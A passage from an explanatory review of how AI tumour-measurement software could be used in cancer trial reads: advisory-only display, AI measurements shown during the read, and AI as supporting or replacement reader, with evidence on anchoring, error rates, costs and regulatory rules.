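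Reviewing every disagreement and every change of category avoids both problems but requires more adjudication. It also covers the bottom row, where both readers change their minds after seeing the same suggestion. They may have corrected a shared mistake or adopted a new one, and their agreement alone is not enough to tell which.

### Baseline and repeat scans

A lock protects a read only if the reader has not already seen AI output for the same patient. Suppose the first reader opens the AI display after the week 8 scan and sees that the software places the edge of the liver tumour further out than she does. At week 16 she may measure the tumour with that outline in mind, even before she opens the new AI result.

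One solution is for readers to lock their assessments of all of a patient's scans, in date order, before opening any AI output. This can work when the centre reads the scans after the patient's last assessment. Some trials need prompt answers, for example to confirm progression while a patient is still on treatment. In those trials, a different radiologist could review the AI output so that the original reader never sees it. That would take more staff, and the original reader could no longer learn from the advice.

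The baseline scan raises a separate difficulty because the software and the reader may select different tumours. In the CROWN analysis of 72 patients with brain metastases, the two central readers selected 32 and 51 target lesions in the brain, and the software selected 68. If the display adds up a different set of lesions, its sum may differ from the reader's even when their measurements of each tumour match.

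After the reader has locked her choice of target lesions, the display could instead show measurements of those lesions and list other candidates separately. She should make any changes to her targets before assessing the follow-up scans, because RECIST 1.1 compares the same lesions over time.

### Whether the adjudicator sees the AI output

Adjudicators handle the cases on which readers disagree, which is the main reason to show them the AI output. The software may have marked a small new tumour that explains the disagreement, and an adjudicator who never sees the mark may miss the tumour too. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* mentions support for adjudication as one purpose a trial could define in advance for an AI tool.

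The main reason not to show the adjudicator the AI measurement is that the adjudicator may adopt the same error as a reader, as in the earlier calculation. The adjudicator could also count the same evidence twice. In the middle row of the table, one reader moved from 58 mm to 61 mm after seeing the AI measurement, while the other stayed at 59 mm. An adjudicator who sees 61 mm, 59 mm and the AI's 62 mm might think that two of the three assessments independently support progression, even though the reader's 61 mm came partly from the AI.

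Even if the trial hides the AI measurement from the adjudicator, a reader's stated reason, such as "agreed with the software's wider outline", could still reveal what the AI found. The trial would also have to withhold such comments and remove any label that shows which read changed.

A trial could also hide only the source of a suggestion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a study of 220 women in which one group of radiologists reviewed marks made by either another radiologist or an AI system. For half the cases, the reviewers did not know which. They could accept or dismiss each mark and add their own. Hiding the source prevents a reviewer from trusting or distrusting a mark because a machine made it, but the reviewer still sees where the mark is.

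The adjudicator could follow the same sequence as the readers, by choosing between the reads, locking the choice and only then opening the AI output. Any later change would be visible, and the software could still draw attention to a missed tumour. This proposed arrangement suits an advisory-only trial better than showing the output at the start, provided the protocol states which of the adjudicator's two decisions counts.

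### What the clinicians see

If the trial has a clinical review panel, the panel receives the result of the human reads and the patient's clinical data, but not the AI output. According to *SNMMI Clinical Trials Network Research Series for Technologists*, the central review charter already specifies whether and when clinical data will enter the central reads. Withholding the AI output from the panel is still a proposal.

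Software often lacks information that the panel has. *Automated RANO 2.0-Aligned Response Assessment for Glioblastoma Clinical Trials* evaluates a program that applies response criteria for brain tumours using only images, without accounting for steroid dose, neurological condition or clinical deterioration. Steroids can make a brain tumour look smaller on a scan, so the program might propose a response in a patient whose doctor has just doubled the dose. Clinicians on the panel would know about the dose, but many could not check the software's outline of the tumour. A radiologist is better placed to judge whether the measurement should be given any weight.

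Keeping AI advisory is harder at the treating hospital. Andrews and colleagues propose that the local radiologist see AI results after the read but not use the tool for clinical decisions. If the radiologist changes 59 mm to 61 mm after seeing the AI results and reports progression, the site investigator may stop the drug, and the AI will have influenced the patient's treatment.

The hospital could prevent this by sending the investigator only the locked read and saving the amendment for the trial's analysis. That is reasonable for a difference of 2 mm, but much harder to defend if the software has helped the radiologist find a definite new tumour. The FDA already asks for trial protocols to include a procedure for handling incidental findings that may matter to a patient's health, and the same procedure could cover serious findings that a radiologist confirms after seeing the AI output.

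Tundra Space's *AI-Driven Tumor Response Evaluation for Solid Tumors*, a copy of the registry record, describes a study planned at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai that will also leave standard care unchanged. About 120 patients will receive either a standard RECIST report or an AI-assisted report. The study had not begun recruiting in July 2026. It will compare the two types of report but will not test the effect of locking a read before showing the AI output.

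### The advisory display and the advisory group

"Advisory panel" may mean an advisory display, which is part of the reading software, or an advisory group, which is a committee that reviews how well the AI performs. An advisory-only workflow can include both.

The software shows its measurement in a display separate from the form where the reader records a decision. If it entered 62 mm in the form, a reader who had measured 59 mm could accept the software's figure by doing nothing. With a separate display, her 59 mm stays in the form unless she changes it. The display can also stay closed until she has locked her read, and the system can record when she opens it. Rules about locking and audit records support this design, but the separate display itself is a proposal.

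The advisory group looks for patterns across many patients. It might find that readers changed the category in 60 of 1,000 reads after seeing the AI output, and that 50 of those changes were towards progression. The software might be correcting a common human error, or it might be drawing tumours too large. The group could ask outside radiologists to measure a sample of the scans without AI, then use their measurements to advise the sponsor whether to keep, change or switch off the display.

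The committee that reviews the software's output should not change any patient's result. If it did, it would become a second adjudicator relying on AI output, and the trial result would no longer be independent of the software. Committee members should not serve as readers in the same trial, because knowing the software's usual output could affect their measurements.

A standing group of this kind is a proposal, but *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* describes related forms of oversight in a governance framework for hospitals that take part in trials. It recommends using AI in trial monitoring to raise alerts within an existing quality system, with set thresholds and a procedure for passing concerns on, and it warns against autonomous oversight by AI. The framework covers trial operations in general and does not describe a committee for tumour reads.

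### The audit trail

An audit trail records who did what, when and with which version of the software. For the first reader in the example, it would contain the locked sum of 59 mm, the time she opened the display, the exact output she saw, any amended sum and her reason for the change. The FDA already asks for an audit trail when readers use computer assistance.

A software update can change a measurement even when the tumour has not changed. If one version measures 62 mm at week 8 and the next measures 66 mm at week 16, some of the apparent growth may come from the update. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a proposal for a bowel disease project, recommends a named version, access logs, approval signatures, a way to return to an earlier version and a ban on uncontrolled self-learning. It also cautions that these controls do not establish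 that a system is scientifically valid.

With both versions of every read, statisticians can calculate the trial's result from the locked reads and again from the final reads. Comparing the results would show how much the amendments changed them. The trial team should choose the main analysis in advance, because otherwise the sponsor could pick the more favourable result.

A reader who knows she can revise her answer may measure less carefully the first time, and the record may not show it. Time stamps can identify a read that took 30 seconds, but not a careless one that took ten minutes. The reader's stated reason for changing her answer may also be one she found after the suggestion had already persuaded her.

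### The rules that apply

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system makes recommendations for human decisions. The article does not require a person to decide before seeing the recommendation, so a workflow that shows AI output from the start could also comply.

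Under the EU AI Act, AI software that is a medical device counts as high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess it, as it usually does for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that amendments had moved their start to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. The Act exempts AI built and put into service solely for scientific research, so it may not cover a tool made only for reading trial scans.

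In the United States, the FDA issued a draft in January 2025 on the use of AI in regulatory decisions about drugs. AgencyIQ's *New research partnership to leverage AI for tumor-based response measures*, an analysis from April 2025, lists its seven steps. A company would:

1. define the question that the AI model helps to answer
2. define the model's context of use
3. assess the risk of using the model
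4. plan how to show that its output is credible
5. carry out the plan
6. document the results and any departures from the plan
7. decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The context of use is the model's exact role in the trial. Here it might be "to provide a second measurement after a radiologist has locked a read". This is a smaller role than deciding the response category on its own, so it should need less evidence. But the description has to match what happens in the trial. If readers change their category in a third of cases after seeing the model's measurement, the model strongly influences the result, even though a human formally makes every final decision.

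The seven steps are not legal requirements. The FDA issued them as draft guidance, and its guidance is generally non-binding even when final.

Whether the software also needs authorisation as a medical device depends on how a trial uses it. Andrews and colleagues say that tools for evaluating trial endpoints generally do not need it. The FDA is more cautious in its imaging guidance, recommending authorised tools but accepting investigational ones that meet the applicable device rules. A sponsor would therefore be wise to settle this with the FDA before the trial starts, especially if treating hospitals will see the output.

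### The costs

Readers have to do the full assessment by hand and then examine the AI output, so the workflow gives up most of the time that software could save by measuring tumours first. The CROWN results suggest how often the second look would take real effort. Across 666 assessments, the software's response category differed from one reader's in 35.1% of cases and from the other's in 33.5%. The two readers differed in 35.7%. These figures apply to brain metastases under modified criteria, and the rates could be quite different for other tumours or criteria.

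For example, a trial with 300 patients, six scans each and two readers produces 3,600 reads. If opening and checking the display takes two minutes per read, the trial needs 120 extra hours of radiologists' time. If the display shows a different category from the reader's in a third of the reads, and each difference takes another five minutes to resolve, that adds 100 hours, not counting any additional adjudication.

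The centre also has to change its software so that it hides AI output until the reader locks the first read, stores two versions of each read and logs each time someone opens the display. Staff must test these functions and train readers to use them. If the current software outlines tumours automatically, the centre would have to switch off that feature for the first read or move it to the display.

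The remaining drawback is that good advice arrives late. The delay is only minutes when a reader opens the display straight after locking. When she must lock the whole series first, a warning about a poor target lesion may come months after baseline, and she would have to measure a replacement on every earlier scan. A tumour she missed at week 8 could go unnoticed until the end of the series, by which time the patient may have spent months on a drug that was no longer working.

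## The case for showing AI measurements during the read

Most of the drawbacks of an advisory-only workflow come from withholding the software's measurements until after the read. The second position in the debate is to show them from the start. The reader opens a follow-up scan and finds an outline and a diameter on each target lesion. She accepts, adjusts or deletes each one, looks for new lesions, judges the non-target disease and signs the result. She is still the reader, unlike in proposals to let software assign the response category alone, but she starts from a scan that is already marked.

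### How the software measures a tumour

At baseline, someone marks a point inside each target lesion. The software then has to find the same lesions on the next scan, although the patient is lying a little differently and has taken a deeper or shallower breath. It uses registration, which stretches and bends one scan until its anatomy matches the other, to estimate where each marked point should now lie.

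A neural network then examines the region around that point and marks which parts of the image belong to the tumour. The software uses this outline to calculate the diameter that RECIST requires. If the network finds no tumour, it can leave the outline empty.

Dahm, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Automated RECIST 1.1 and Volumetric RECIST Target Lesion Response Evaluation*, tested software of this kind on 58 patients with advanced melanoma. A colleague had already chosen the 114 target lesions. Three radiologists from different hospitals measured them by hand, and the software measured them without anyone checking its outlines. On average, the software's diameters were within 1 mm of the radiologists' mean for each lesion and within 2 mm for each patient's sum of diameters.

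Those averages hide some large errors. In ten patients, the three radiologists and the software's diameter and volume measurements did not all agree on whether the disease had progressed. The software had missed or mismeasured a lesion in four of these patients, and a radiologist had done so in one. Three more patients were close to a threshold, and in the other two an irregular tumour shape made the diameter and volume results differ.

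In one of the threshold cases, which resembles the worked example, the radiologists measured growth of 19.7%, 21.5% and 19.9%, and the software measured 17.0%. Only the second radiologist would have declared progression. If all three had seen the software's figure first, they might well have agreed on stable disease, but the scan would have been no easier to read.

### Where the measurement fails

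Each step depends on the one before it. In *Unstable Prompts, Unreliable Segmentations*, Rocholl, Smit and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when registration puts the point in the wrong place. They ran ULS23, a research model that expects the tumour to be at the centre of the box of image data it receives, on 300 scans from patients with melanoma.

Most registration errors were small, but a notable number exceeded 10 mm. The model outlined tumours less accurately on follow-up scans than at baseline. It also matched lesions by choosing the outlined object nearest the centre of the box. If a registration error has shifted that centre, the object may be a neighbouring tumour.

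The model missed the lesion or matched the wrong object in 26.3% of cases at baseline and 31.8% at follow-up. In another 31% of follow-up cases, the tumour had disappeared and the model correctly outlined nothing, so errors made up nearly half of the remaining follow-up cases. Registration cannot explain all of these errors, because the error rate was already high at baseline, where the boxes were centred on the lesions.

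To isolate the effect of a misplaced point, the team took the 30 lesions that the model had outlined best and moved the box away from each in steps of 5 mm. The model matched every lesion with no shift, fewer than half at 10 mm, and almost none beyond 25 mm.

These error rates cover every visible metastasis and come from one research model that was not designed to compare scans over time. Dahm and colleagues found far fewer failures using different software and a few chosen targets. But in both studies, the software sometimes lost a lesion altogether.

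Suppose that in the worked example, where the nadir is 50 mm, the true sum is now 61 mm, but the software misses a 12 mm lesion and displays 49 mm. The patient appears to have a partial response although the disease has progressed, and 49 mm becomes the new nadir, so the error also affects later scans. A radiologist who checks each outline should notice that one is missing. She is much less likely to notice an outline that is 2 mm too wide, because she might have drawn it that way herself.

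### Human variability as error

Supporters of showing AI measurements argue that unaided reads are unreliable. The review *Artificial Intelligence for RECIST-Based Radiologic Treatment Response Assessment in Solid Tumors* bases its case for AI on that problem and on the time manual assessment takes. On this view, the difference between 59 mm and 64 mm in the earlier example is mostly noise, and the adjudicator is choosing between two noisy measurements.

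Repeat measurements by the same person support this view. In one study in the review by Smesseim and colleagues, the median difference between readers measuring a single lesion ranged from 4.3% to 11.4%, depending on the scan and the readers. When the same reader measured a lesion again, the median difference was 4.9% to 9.6%. A radiologist whose measurements differ by that much has placed the callipers slightly differently rather than formed two independent opinions about the tumour.

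Other studies attribute more of the variation to readers' habits. In one study of ovarian cancer, differences between readers accounted for 85% of the total variation in measurement. A shared outline could reduce this variation too, because radiologists who draw loosely around a tumour and those who draw tightly would start from the same edge.

Consistent measurements can also be useful when they are wrong, because RECIST depends mainly on change. If the software makes every diameter 10% too large, a nadir of 50 mm becomes 55 mm and a current sum of 61 mm becomes 67.1 mm, but the growth is still 22%.

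A fixed error does not cancel out. If the software adds 2 mm to each of five lesions, the nadir becomes 60 mm and the current sum 71 mm. Measured growth is then 18%, and the software misses the progression. Even a proportional error cancels only if the reader treats it the same way each time. If she corrects the outlines at one scan and accepts them at the next, the difference in correction will look like growth.

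Help with measurement also doesn't resolve some disagreements between readers. In the CROWN trial analysis, Lu and colleagues found that the software's diameters correlated closely with those of both central readers (about 0.94, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). But outlines of the chosen tumours would not have settled the readers' disagreement about which tumours to choose.

### A test with 23 readers

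Max de Grauw, Alessa Hering and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested this arrangement and published the results in *Radiology Advances* in July 2026. According to EMJ's *ECR 2026* (2026), a report on the radiology congress where the team presented the work, 15 radiologists and 8 residents assessed follow-up CT scans from 212 cancer patients with 539 lesions.

The study compared three conditions. Readers measured the lesions without help, saw the AI's measurements, or saw measurements that a radiologist had made earlier without AI. The researchers told readers that the radiologist's measurements also came from AI, so that the source would not affect their trust.

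AI help saved 36 seconds per patient (95% confidence interval 22 to 53 seconds). Fraunhofer MEVIS, the German research institute that developed the AI, puts the saving at about a third, which implies that an unaided assessment took a little under two minutes. In the earlier example of a trial with 3,600 reads, AI help would save 36 hours, whereas checking an advisory display would add 120 hours.

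Agreement between readers also improved. Without help, two radiologists' sums differed by more than 20% in 43.4% of cases. That share fell to 28.3% with AI measurements and to 17.4% with the earlier radiologist's measurements. Agreement on the RECIST outcome rose by 7.7% with AI (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 12.7%) and by 13.3% with the radiologist's measurements (8.6% to 18.1%). EMJ reports that the pattern held across levels of experience.

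For individual lesions, by contrast, the variability of readers' measurements relative to an expert reference standard rose with AI help, by 1.32 mm (0.83 to 1.91 mm). The researchers call this increase small. AI help had no clear effect on the average change in patients' sums, which differed by only 0.38 mm from the unaided result. There is therefore no sign that the software consistently raised or lowered sums, though large errors in opposite directions could also average out to near zero.

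The reliability of the 1.32 mm figure depends on the standard it was measured against, which EMJ calls a consensus standard without describing how the experts reached consensus. If they measured by hand, their habits may have matched those of the unaided readers, and some of the apparent loss of accuracy could come from software that places edges differently without being wrong. If they worked from the AI's outlines, the standard would favour the software, and the true loss could be larger.

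Fraunhofer MEVIS reports the time saving and the gain in agreement, but not the increase in lesion-level variability. It has a commercial interest in the result because the study's algorithms form the core of its OncoChange product.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

The most revealing result came from the condition that showed readers the earlier radiologist's measurements. Large differences between readers fell by more than half, even though that radiologist had worked unaided, like the readers whose sums so often differed by more than 20%.

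If the earlier radiologist was unusually accurate, some of that gain may reflect better reading. But readers would also have agreed more if the radiologist had been average, because they all started from the same figures. The higher agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether their readings were more accurate.

A simple model shows why. Suppose each reader's own measurement of a sum has a typical random error *s*, and the software's suggestion is wrong by *b*. Each reader settles on a weighted average, giving weight *w* to the suggestion and 1 − *w* to her own measurement. The typical difference between two readers is then √2 × (1 − *w*) × *s*. This does not depend on *b*, so agreement improves by the same amount however wrong the suggestion is.

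Each reader's typical distance from the truth does depend on *b* and equals √((1 − *w*)² × *s*² + *w*² × *b*²). In the table, *s* is 4 mm and *w* is one half.

| Suggestion | Typical difference between two readers | Typical error of each reader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 mm | 4.0 mm |
| Correct | 2.8 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Wrong by 4 mm | 2.8 mm | 2.8 mm |
| Wrong by 8 mm | 2.8 mm | 4.5 mm |

In this model, a suggestion as inaccurate as the reader's own measurement still improves her result, because averaging two imperfect figures reduces random error. With these numbers, the suggestion makes her less accurate than she would be alone only if it is wrong by more than about 6.9 mm.

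In the bottom row, however, readers agree much more closely but are less accurate. In the reader study, they similarly agreed more with each other but varied slightly more relative to the expert standard. This does not prove that the suggestions misled anyone, because a few lost lesions that readers failed to correct, or a quirk in the reference standard, could have the same effect. But the gain in agreement cannot by itself justify showing the suggestions.

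The model also assumes that readers give every suggestion the same weight. A good reader would give almost none to an outline drawn around the wrong tumour, so gross errors might do less harm than the model predicts. Small errors are harder to recognise, and near a threshold they can change the category.

### What could separate better reading from anchoring

Researchers would need to measure two things, how far a suggestion moves readers and whether the movement brings them closer to the truth.

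Estimating the weight *w* that readers give to the AI suggestion requires aided and unaided reads of the same scan. If unaided readers average 59 mm, the software gives 62 mm and aided readers average 61 mm, the readers have moved two thirds of the way to the suggestion. Across many scans, this fraction estimates *w*. The Radboud study collected reads of every scan with and without help, so its data could provide this estimate. Experiments with deliberately altered suggestions can test this influence more directly.

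For the second, researchers need a reference made by experts who have not seen the software's output. The most informative cases are those where the software differs clearly from that reference. If aided readers are further from the reference than unaided readers in those cases, and on the same side as the software, the suggestion has led them into error. Researchers can then compare this harm with the benefit in cases where the software was closer to the reference than the readers were.

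Repeat scans taken minutes apart, like those in the lung cancer study described earlier, offer a partial check without experts, because any measured growth is error. But software that makes the same mistake on both scans would still pass this test.

Survival data provide a check on tumour measurements from outside radiology. *New AI criteria boost accuracy of mesothelioma staging* (Allan, 2026) reports on ARTIMES, a set of AI-assisted criteria for a cancer of the lining of the lung. The criteria use volume because the tumour grows in a crescent, so its diameter is a poor guide to its size. When researchers applied ARTIMES to trial data, progression-free survival correlated more strongly with overall survival than it did under the standard criteria. ARTIMES also detected progression more than five weeks earlier, though it still requires a radiologist's oversight.

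The improvement reported in The ASCO Post's *AI-Assisted Tumor Volume Response Criteria Outperform Physician Assessments and RECIST Criteria* may come from using volume, because ARTIMES changed what was measured as well as who measured it. A test of AI help under RECIST would have to keep the criteria the same and compare how well aided and unaided reads predict survival.

### A precedent from liver biopsies

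Regulators have already accepted AI help during the read for one trial endpoint. AIM-NASH, a tool from the US company PathAI, scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat, inflammation and scarring damage the liver. Pathologists grade fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, swollen liver cells (ballooning) from 0 to 2 and scarring from 0 to 4. They disagree about these grades much as radiologists disagree about tumours.

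The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted the tool for this purpose in early 2025. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) allows a single central pathologist to use it both to select patients for a trial and to assess the trial's results. The pathologist checks that the sample is usable, reviews the AI's scores and accepts or rejects each one. She does not have to record her own scores first.

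The FDA (2025) qualified AIM-NASH in December, making it the first AI tool the agency had qualified for drug development. The agency holds pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation. It also notes that several experts currently assess each biopsy independently in MASH trials, and that AIM-NASH could reduce the time and resources needed. The EMA's version of the workflow needs only one pathologist for most biopsies, so the tool does more than add a suggestion to an ordinary two-reader system.

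As well as agreement among people who had seen the same scores, the evidence included PathAI's comparison of AI-based reads with a reference. Two central pathologists set the reference, and a third settled disagreements. The EMA concluded that the AI-based reads matched it at least as well as individual pathologists did for fat and scarring, and better for inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which pathologists vary most. The FDA more cautiously describes the results as similar to those of individual pathologists.

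Some of the earlier comparisons made the software look better than a like-for-like test would have, because they tested it against a consensus, which is steadier than one person's opinion and so easier to agree with. On one set of biopsies, the software's weighted kappa for fat, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.68 against a consensus of three pathologists, while individual pathologists averaged 0.55 against each other.

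The rule for rejecting a score is also weaker than it first appears. In the workflow the EMA reviewed, a pathologist accepts the AI's score if it is within one point of her own. A difference of two points sends the biopsy to a second pathologist, and if the two cannot agree, the first one's scores are final. Ballooning is scored from 0 to 2, so a pathologist who would give a 1 can never differ from the AI by enough to trigger this review. Yet one point can matter, because some of the trials used to develop the tool admitted only patients who scored at least 1 on every component.

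The EMA says rejections have been negligible so far. Because the tolerance is so wide, this is weak evidence that pathologists would have reached the same scores alone. The agency was concerned that a trial could end up with most biopsies scored mainly by AI and the rejected ones scored by two people. It advises drug developers to test whether a drug's apparent effect depends on the scoring method.

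The qualification covers only the locked version of the software, and a major change may require a new qualification. Drug companies must document even minor changes when they apply for approval. PathAI plans to monitor how often pathologists differ from the tool by one or two points, and to collect more cases with scores that were rare in its training data. Because all the existing data came from the United States, the EMA recommended including pathologists from other countries in any further validation.

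AIM-NASH shows that regulators will accept a workflow in which the reader sees the AI's answer before deciding, if the developer has tested that workflow against experts reading without the AI. A tumour measurement tool would need more evidence, because a biopsy score describes one sample, whereas RECIST requires the software to follow the same lesions through a series of scans. Losing a lesion can distort both the current response category and the nadir.

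The EMA's approval also specifies a single model of slide scanner. A cancer trial collects CT scans from many hospitals with different machines, so its sponsor would have to show that the software measures consistently across them. EMJ reports that the Radboud team has called for further validation on other imaging systems and in patients from other countries.

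## The case for letting AI act as a reader

A reader who never sees the software's measurement cannot drift towards it. Some specialists would therefore let the software do its own read, hidden from the human readers, and give that read a formal role in the trial.

Letting the software act as a reader keeps the human read independent, as the advisory-only workflow does, but gives the software more authority. In an advisory-only trial, the software's 62 mm changes nothing unless a radiologist decides it should. If the software is a reader, the radiologist's 59 mm still stands as she recorded it, but the software's 62 mm can determine whether anyone else examines the scan and, in some designs, can become the recorded result.

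### Supporting, replacing or standing alone

The most cautious design uses AI as a supporting reader. One radiologist and the AI assess the same scans separately. If they reach the same response category, the radiologist's read stands and no second radiologist is needed. If they differ, a second radiologist reads the scans, and an adjudicator settles any disagreement between the two radiologists.

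A bolder design replaces the second radiologist with the software. When the human and AI reads differ, an adjudicator chooses between them. In the boldest design, the software does the central review alone, and the only human assessments come from doctors at the treating hospital.

| Design | If human and AI agree | If they differ | Can the AI's result become the trial's result? |
|---|---|---|---|
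| Supporting reader | One human read stands | Second human reads, then an adjudicator if needed | No |
| Replacement reader | Shared category stands | Adjudicator chooses | Yes |
| Sole central reader | No central human read to compare | No central human read to compare | Yes, always |

Besides saving radiologists' time, an AI reader could counter a bias in local reads. Andrews and colleagues note that local doctors may classify patients on the new drug as responders so that they can stay on it, and patients in the control group as non-responders so that they can switch. Software without information about the treatment has no such motive. Friends of Cancer Research's *ai.RECIST Project*, which describes a study comparing AI tools, suggests using AI to verify local assessments and so speed up central review.

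An AI reader could also catch errors that two radiologists would share, provided the program fails on different patients.

### A test with deliberately bad models

*The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2025) tested the first two designs against ordinary double reading by humans. The whole team works at Novartis, which makes secukinumab, the drug in both trials they used. The patients had axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Readers scored damage on their X-rays at 24 corners of the vertebrae, each from 0 (normal) to 3 (fused to its neighbour), and the endpoint was the change in the total score over two years.

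The team trained its software on MEASURE I, a trial with 361 patients. The software's balanced accuracy was a mediocre 65%. This is the share of scores it got right within each of the four grades, averaged over the grades. The researchers then simulated each design using the human scores already collected in the trial. If the software could not score a patient, this counted as a disagreement and a second human was needed.

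| Design | Patients needing a second human reader | Patients needing arbitration | Human reads per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 100% | 48.9% | 249 |
| AI as supporting reader | 59.8% | 39.2% | 199 |
| AI as replacement reader | 0% | 59.8% | 160 |

The last column counts an arbitration as one read. If an arbitration costs *k* times as much as a read, the supporting design costs the equivalent of 159.8 + 39.2*k* reads per 100 patients and the replacement design costs 100 + 59.8*k*. These are equal when *k* is about 2.9, which matches the team's finding that the supporting design became cheaper once an arbitration cost three times as much as a read. The real trial sent only the 5% most discrepant cases to arbitration, so the savings compared with actual practice could be quite different.

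To see what would happen if the software failed, the team replaced it with two useless models. One gave every corner a random score from 0 to 3, and the other scored every corner as 0.

With the trained software, the average damage score was about 10 points under all three designs. With the random model, it was 18.9 under the replacement design, because that design averages the AI's score into the result. A random model does little damage to the data under the supporting design, which leaves the AI's score out. The model disagrees with the radiologist so often that nearly every patient gets a second human reader, so the sponsor pays the ordinary price of double reading.

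The all-zero model did less harm, even in the replacement design, because about 80% of the corners really were normal.

In MEASURE I, damage worsened by 0.27 points more in the control group than in the treated group, both when two humans read the X-rays and when AI was a supporting reader. The difference was 0.28 with AI as a replacement. The replacement design overestimated damage at both visits, but subtracting one visit's score from the other's removed most of the error.

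It did not disappear in PREVENT, a second trial of the same drug in patients with much milder disease, over 90% of whom had no damage. There the replacement design made the control group appear to improve slightly, by 0.10 points, and the treated group appear to worsen by 0.09. The spread of the changes was also roughly three times as wide as with two humans. The number of patients a trial needs grows with the square of that spread, so a trial read this way would need eight or nine times as many to detect the same difference. The supporting design's results stayed close to those of the two human readers.

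Both trials were weak tests of whether AI preserves a treatment effect, because neither had found a significant difference on this endpoint. In MEASURE I, the control patients had switched to the drug after 16 or 24 weeks, so by the two-year scan everyone had been taking it for most of that period. These trials would therefore not have revealed whether a design blurred a real effect. The paper's tables of treatment effects also cover only the trained software, not the useless models.

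Along with its savings, the supporting design may hide some disagreements between radiologists. Human readers disagreed about 48.9% of patients in the double-reading design, but the supporting design sent only 39.2% to arbitration. If the simulation used the same human reads throughout, the gap of nearly 10 in every 100 patients is made up of cases where two radiologists would have disagreed but the software's read matched the first radiologist's. About a fifth of the human disagreements would then have gone undetected.

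### From spinal X-rays to tumour scans

The supporting design's main protection would also apply under RECIST. The software's category would still never enter the result, and software that produced random categories would still usually trigger a second human read.

The design protects less well against software whose errors are plausible. Suppose a program proposes stable disease for every patient. Of 1,000 patients assessed, 200 have progressed, and each radiologist independently mistakes 10% of those for stable disease. With two radiologists, both miss 2 patients and they disagree about 36. An adjudicator who is wrong in a tenth of disagreements misses about 4 more, for a total of 6. With the program as supporting reader, the first radiologist misses 20 patients and the program's proposal matches each time, so no one reviews those cases. The adjudicator misses about 2 of the remaining patients,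 for a total of 22.

The spinal study's equivalent of this program was the all-zero model, which looked harmless because a few missed points barely change an average of 10. Under RECIST, a missed progression changes the patient's category and the length of progression-free survival.

A human and a program also have more room to differ under RECIST, because readers choose their own target lesions, whereas everyone who scores a spine looks at the same 24 corners. In the replacement design, an adjudicator who prefers the software's read would accept its choice of lesions as well as its measurements, and the trial might then follow those lesions for years.

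The CROWN analysis allows a rough estimate of how far AI could reduce the number of reads. The software's category differed from each central reader's in about a third of assessments of brain metastases. In the earlier example of 300 patients with six scans each, two radiologists perform 3,600 reads. With AI as supporting reader, the first radiologist performs 1,800 and a second reads only the 630 or so where the first and the software disagree, for a total of about 2,430 before adjudication. That is nearly a third fewer reads, if the rate of disagreement is similar for other tumours.

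### How well software assigns response categories

Few researchers have tested software on the whole task of response assessment. *Artificial Intelligence for RECIST-Based Radiologic Treatment Response Assessment in Solid Tumors*, a systematic review from March 2026, searched five databases and found 1,947 records. Only four studies had software assign a response category and then compared the result with a reference. The reviewers judged the overall risk of bias in this evidence to be high.

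Two of the four studies used language models to extract the category from radiologists' written reports. One study's model was right for 89% of reports from its own hospital and the same share from an outside trial, but the outside set contained only 37 reports. The other study compared two general-purpose models on patients with cancer of the upper throat. After the first course of chemotherapy, one was right 96.5% of the time and the other 82.9%. Such tools can help collect results from old records, but they cannot act as independent readers because a radiologist has to read the scan first.

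The other two studies worked from images. Dahm and colleagues' software, described earlier, reached kappas of 0.67 to 0.76 against radiologists, but a person had chosen the target lesions and the software did not look for new ones. A program from a Chinese team led by Liu came closer to a full read. It outlined liver metastases on MRI, chose up to five targets, looked for new lesions and applied the RECIST rules. In a later group of 30 patients, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 77% for a senior radiologist and 65% for a junior one. Its kappa against the reference was 0.60, but with so few patients the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.84.

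The program's outlines overlapped well with the manual ones, so most of its errors came from other steps. A small mistake in choosing target lesions, adding up diameters or spotting a new lesion can change the response category, and these mistakes accumulate.

The newest systems use a large language model to run the whole process. *LesionAgent* (Rokuss, Valanarasu et al., 2026) describes one that takes a series of CT scans and returns a response category for each visit. A language model (in the best version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5) operates existing imaging programs that find, outline and track tumours. It checks their output by viewing slices of the scan, and keeps a register of every lesion at every visit. An ordinary program then measures the outlines and applies the RECIST rules. When the team let the language model choose the category instead, balanced accuracy on one dataset fell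 from 95% to 79%.

That dataset came from routine care and contained 23 follow-up scans from 14 patients. LesionAgent agreed with the radiologists' category on 20 of the 23, including all four that were not stable disease. A program that always answered "stable disease" would have agreed on 19. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because that program would score only 33%. However, LesionAgent's balanced accuracy of 95% relies on only four scans outside the stable category, and the team had used the same dataset to develop the system's instructions. The reference also left out new and non-target lesions because the radiologists' records covered only target lesions.

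On a second, harder dataset of 33 lung cancer patients receiving immunotherapy, LesionAgent's balanced accuracy was 79%. The researchers derived the reference categories from two radiation oncologists' outlines of every lung tumour of at least 1 cm, including new tumours. LesionAgent missed 5 of the 11 progressions. In two of these, it had waited for the next scan to confirm a new lesion, as RECIST allows for doubtful findings, but the dataset had no next scan. A trial with later scans might have recovered those two progression dates.

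Across both datasets, LesionAgent wrongly declared progression at 2 of 56 follow-ups. The same imaging programs, linked by fixed rules instead of the language model, did so at 33, mostly because they counted tumours missed at baseline as new. Used as a reader, the rule-based version would have sent more than half of all assessments to an adjudicator unnecessarily.

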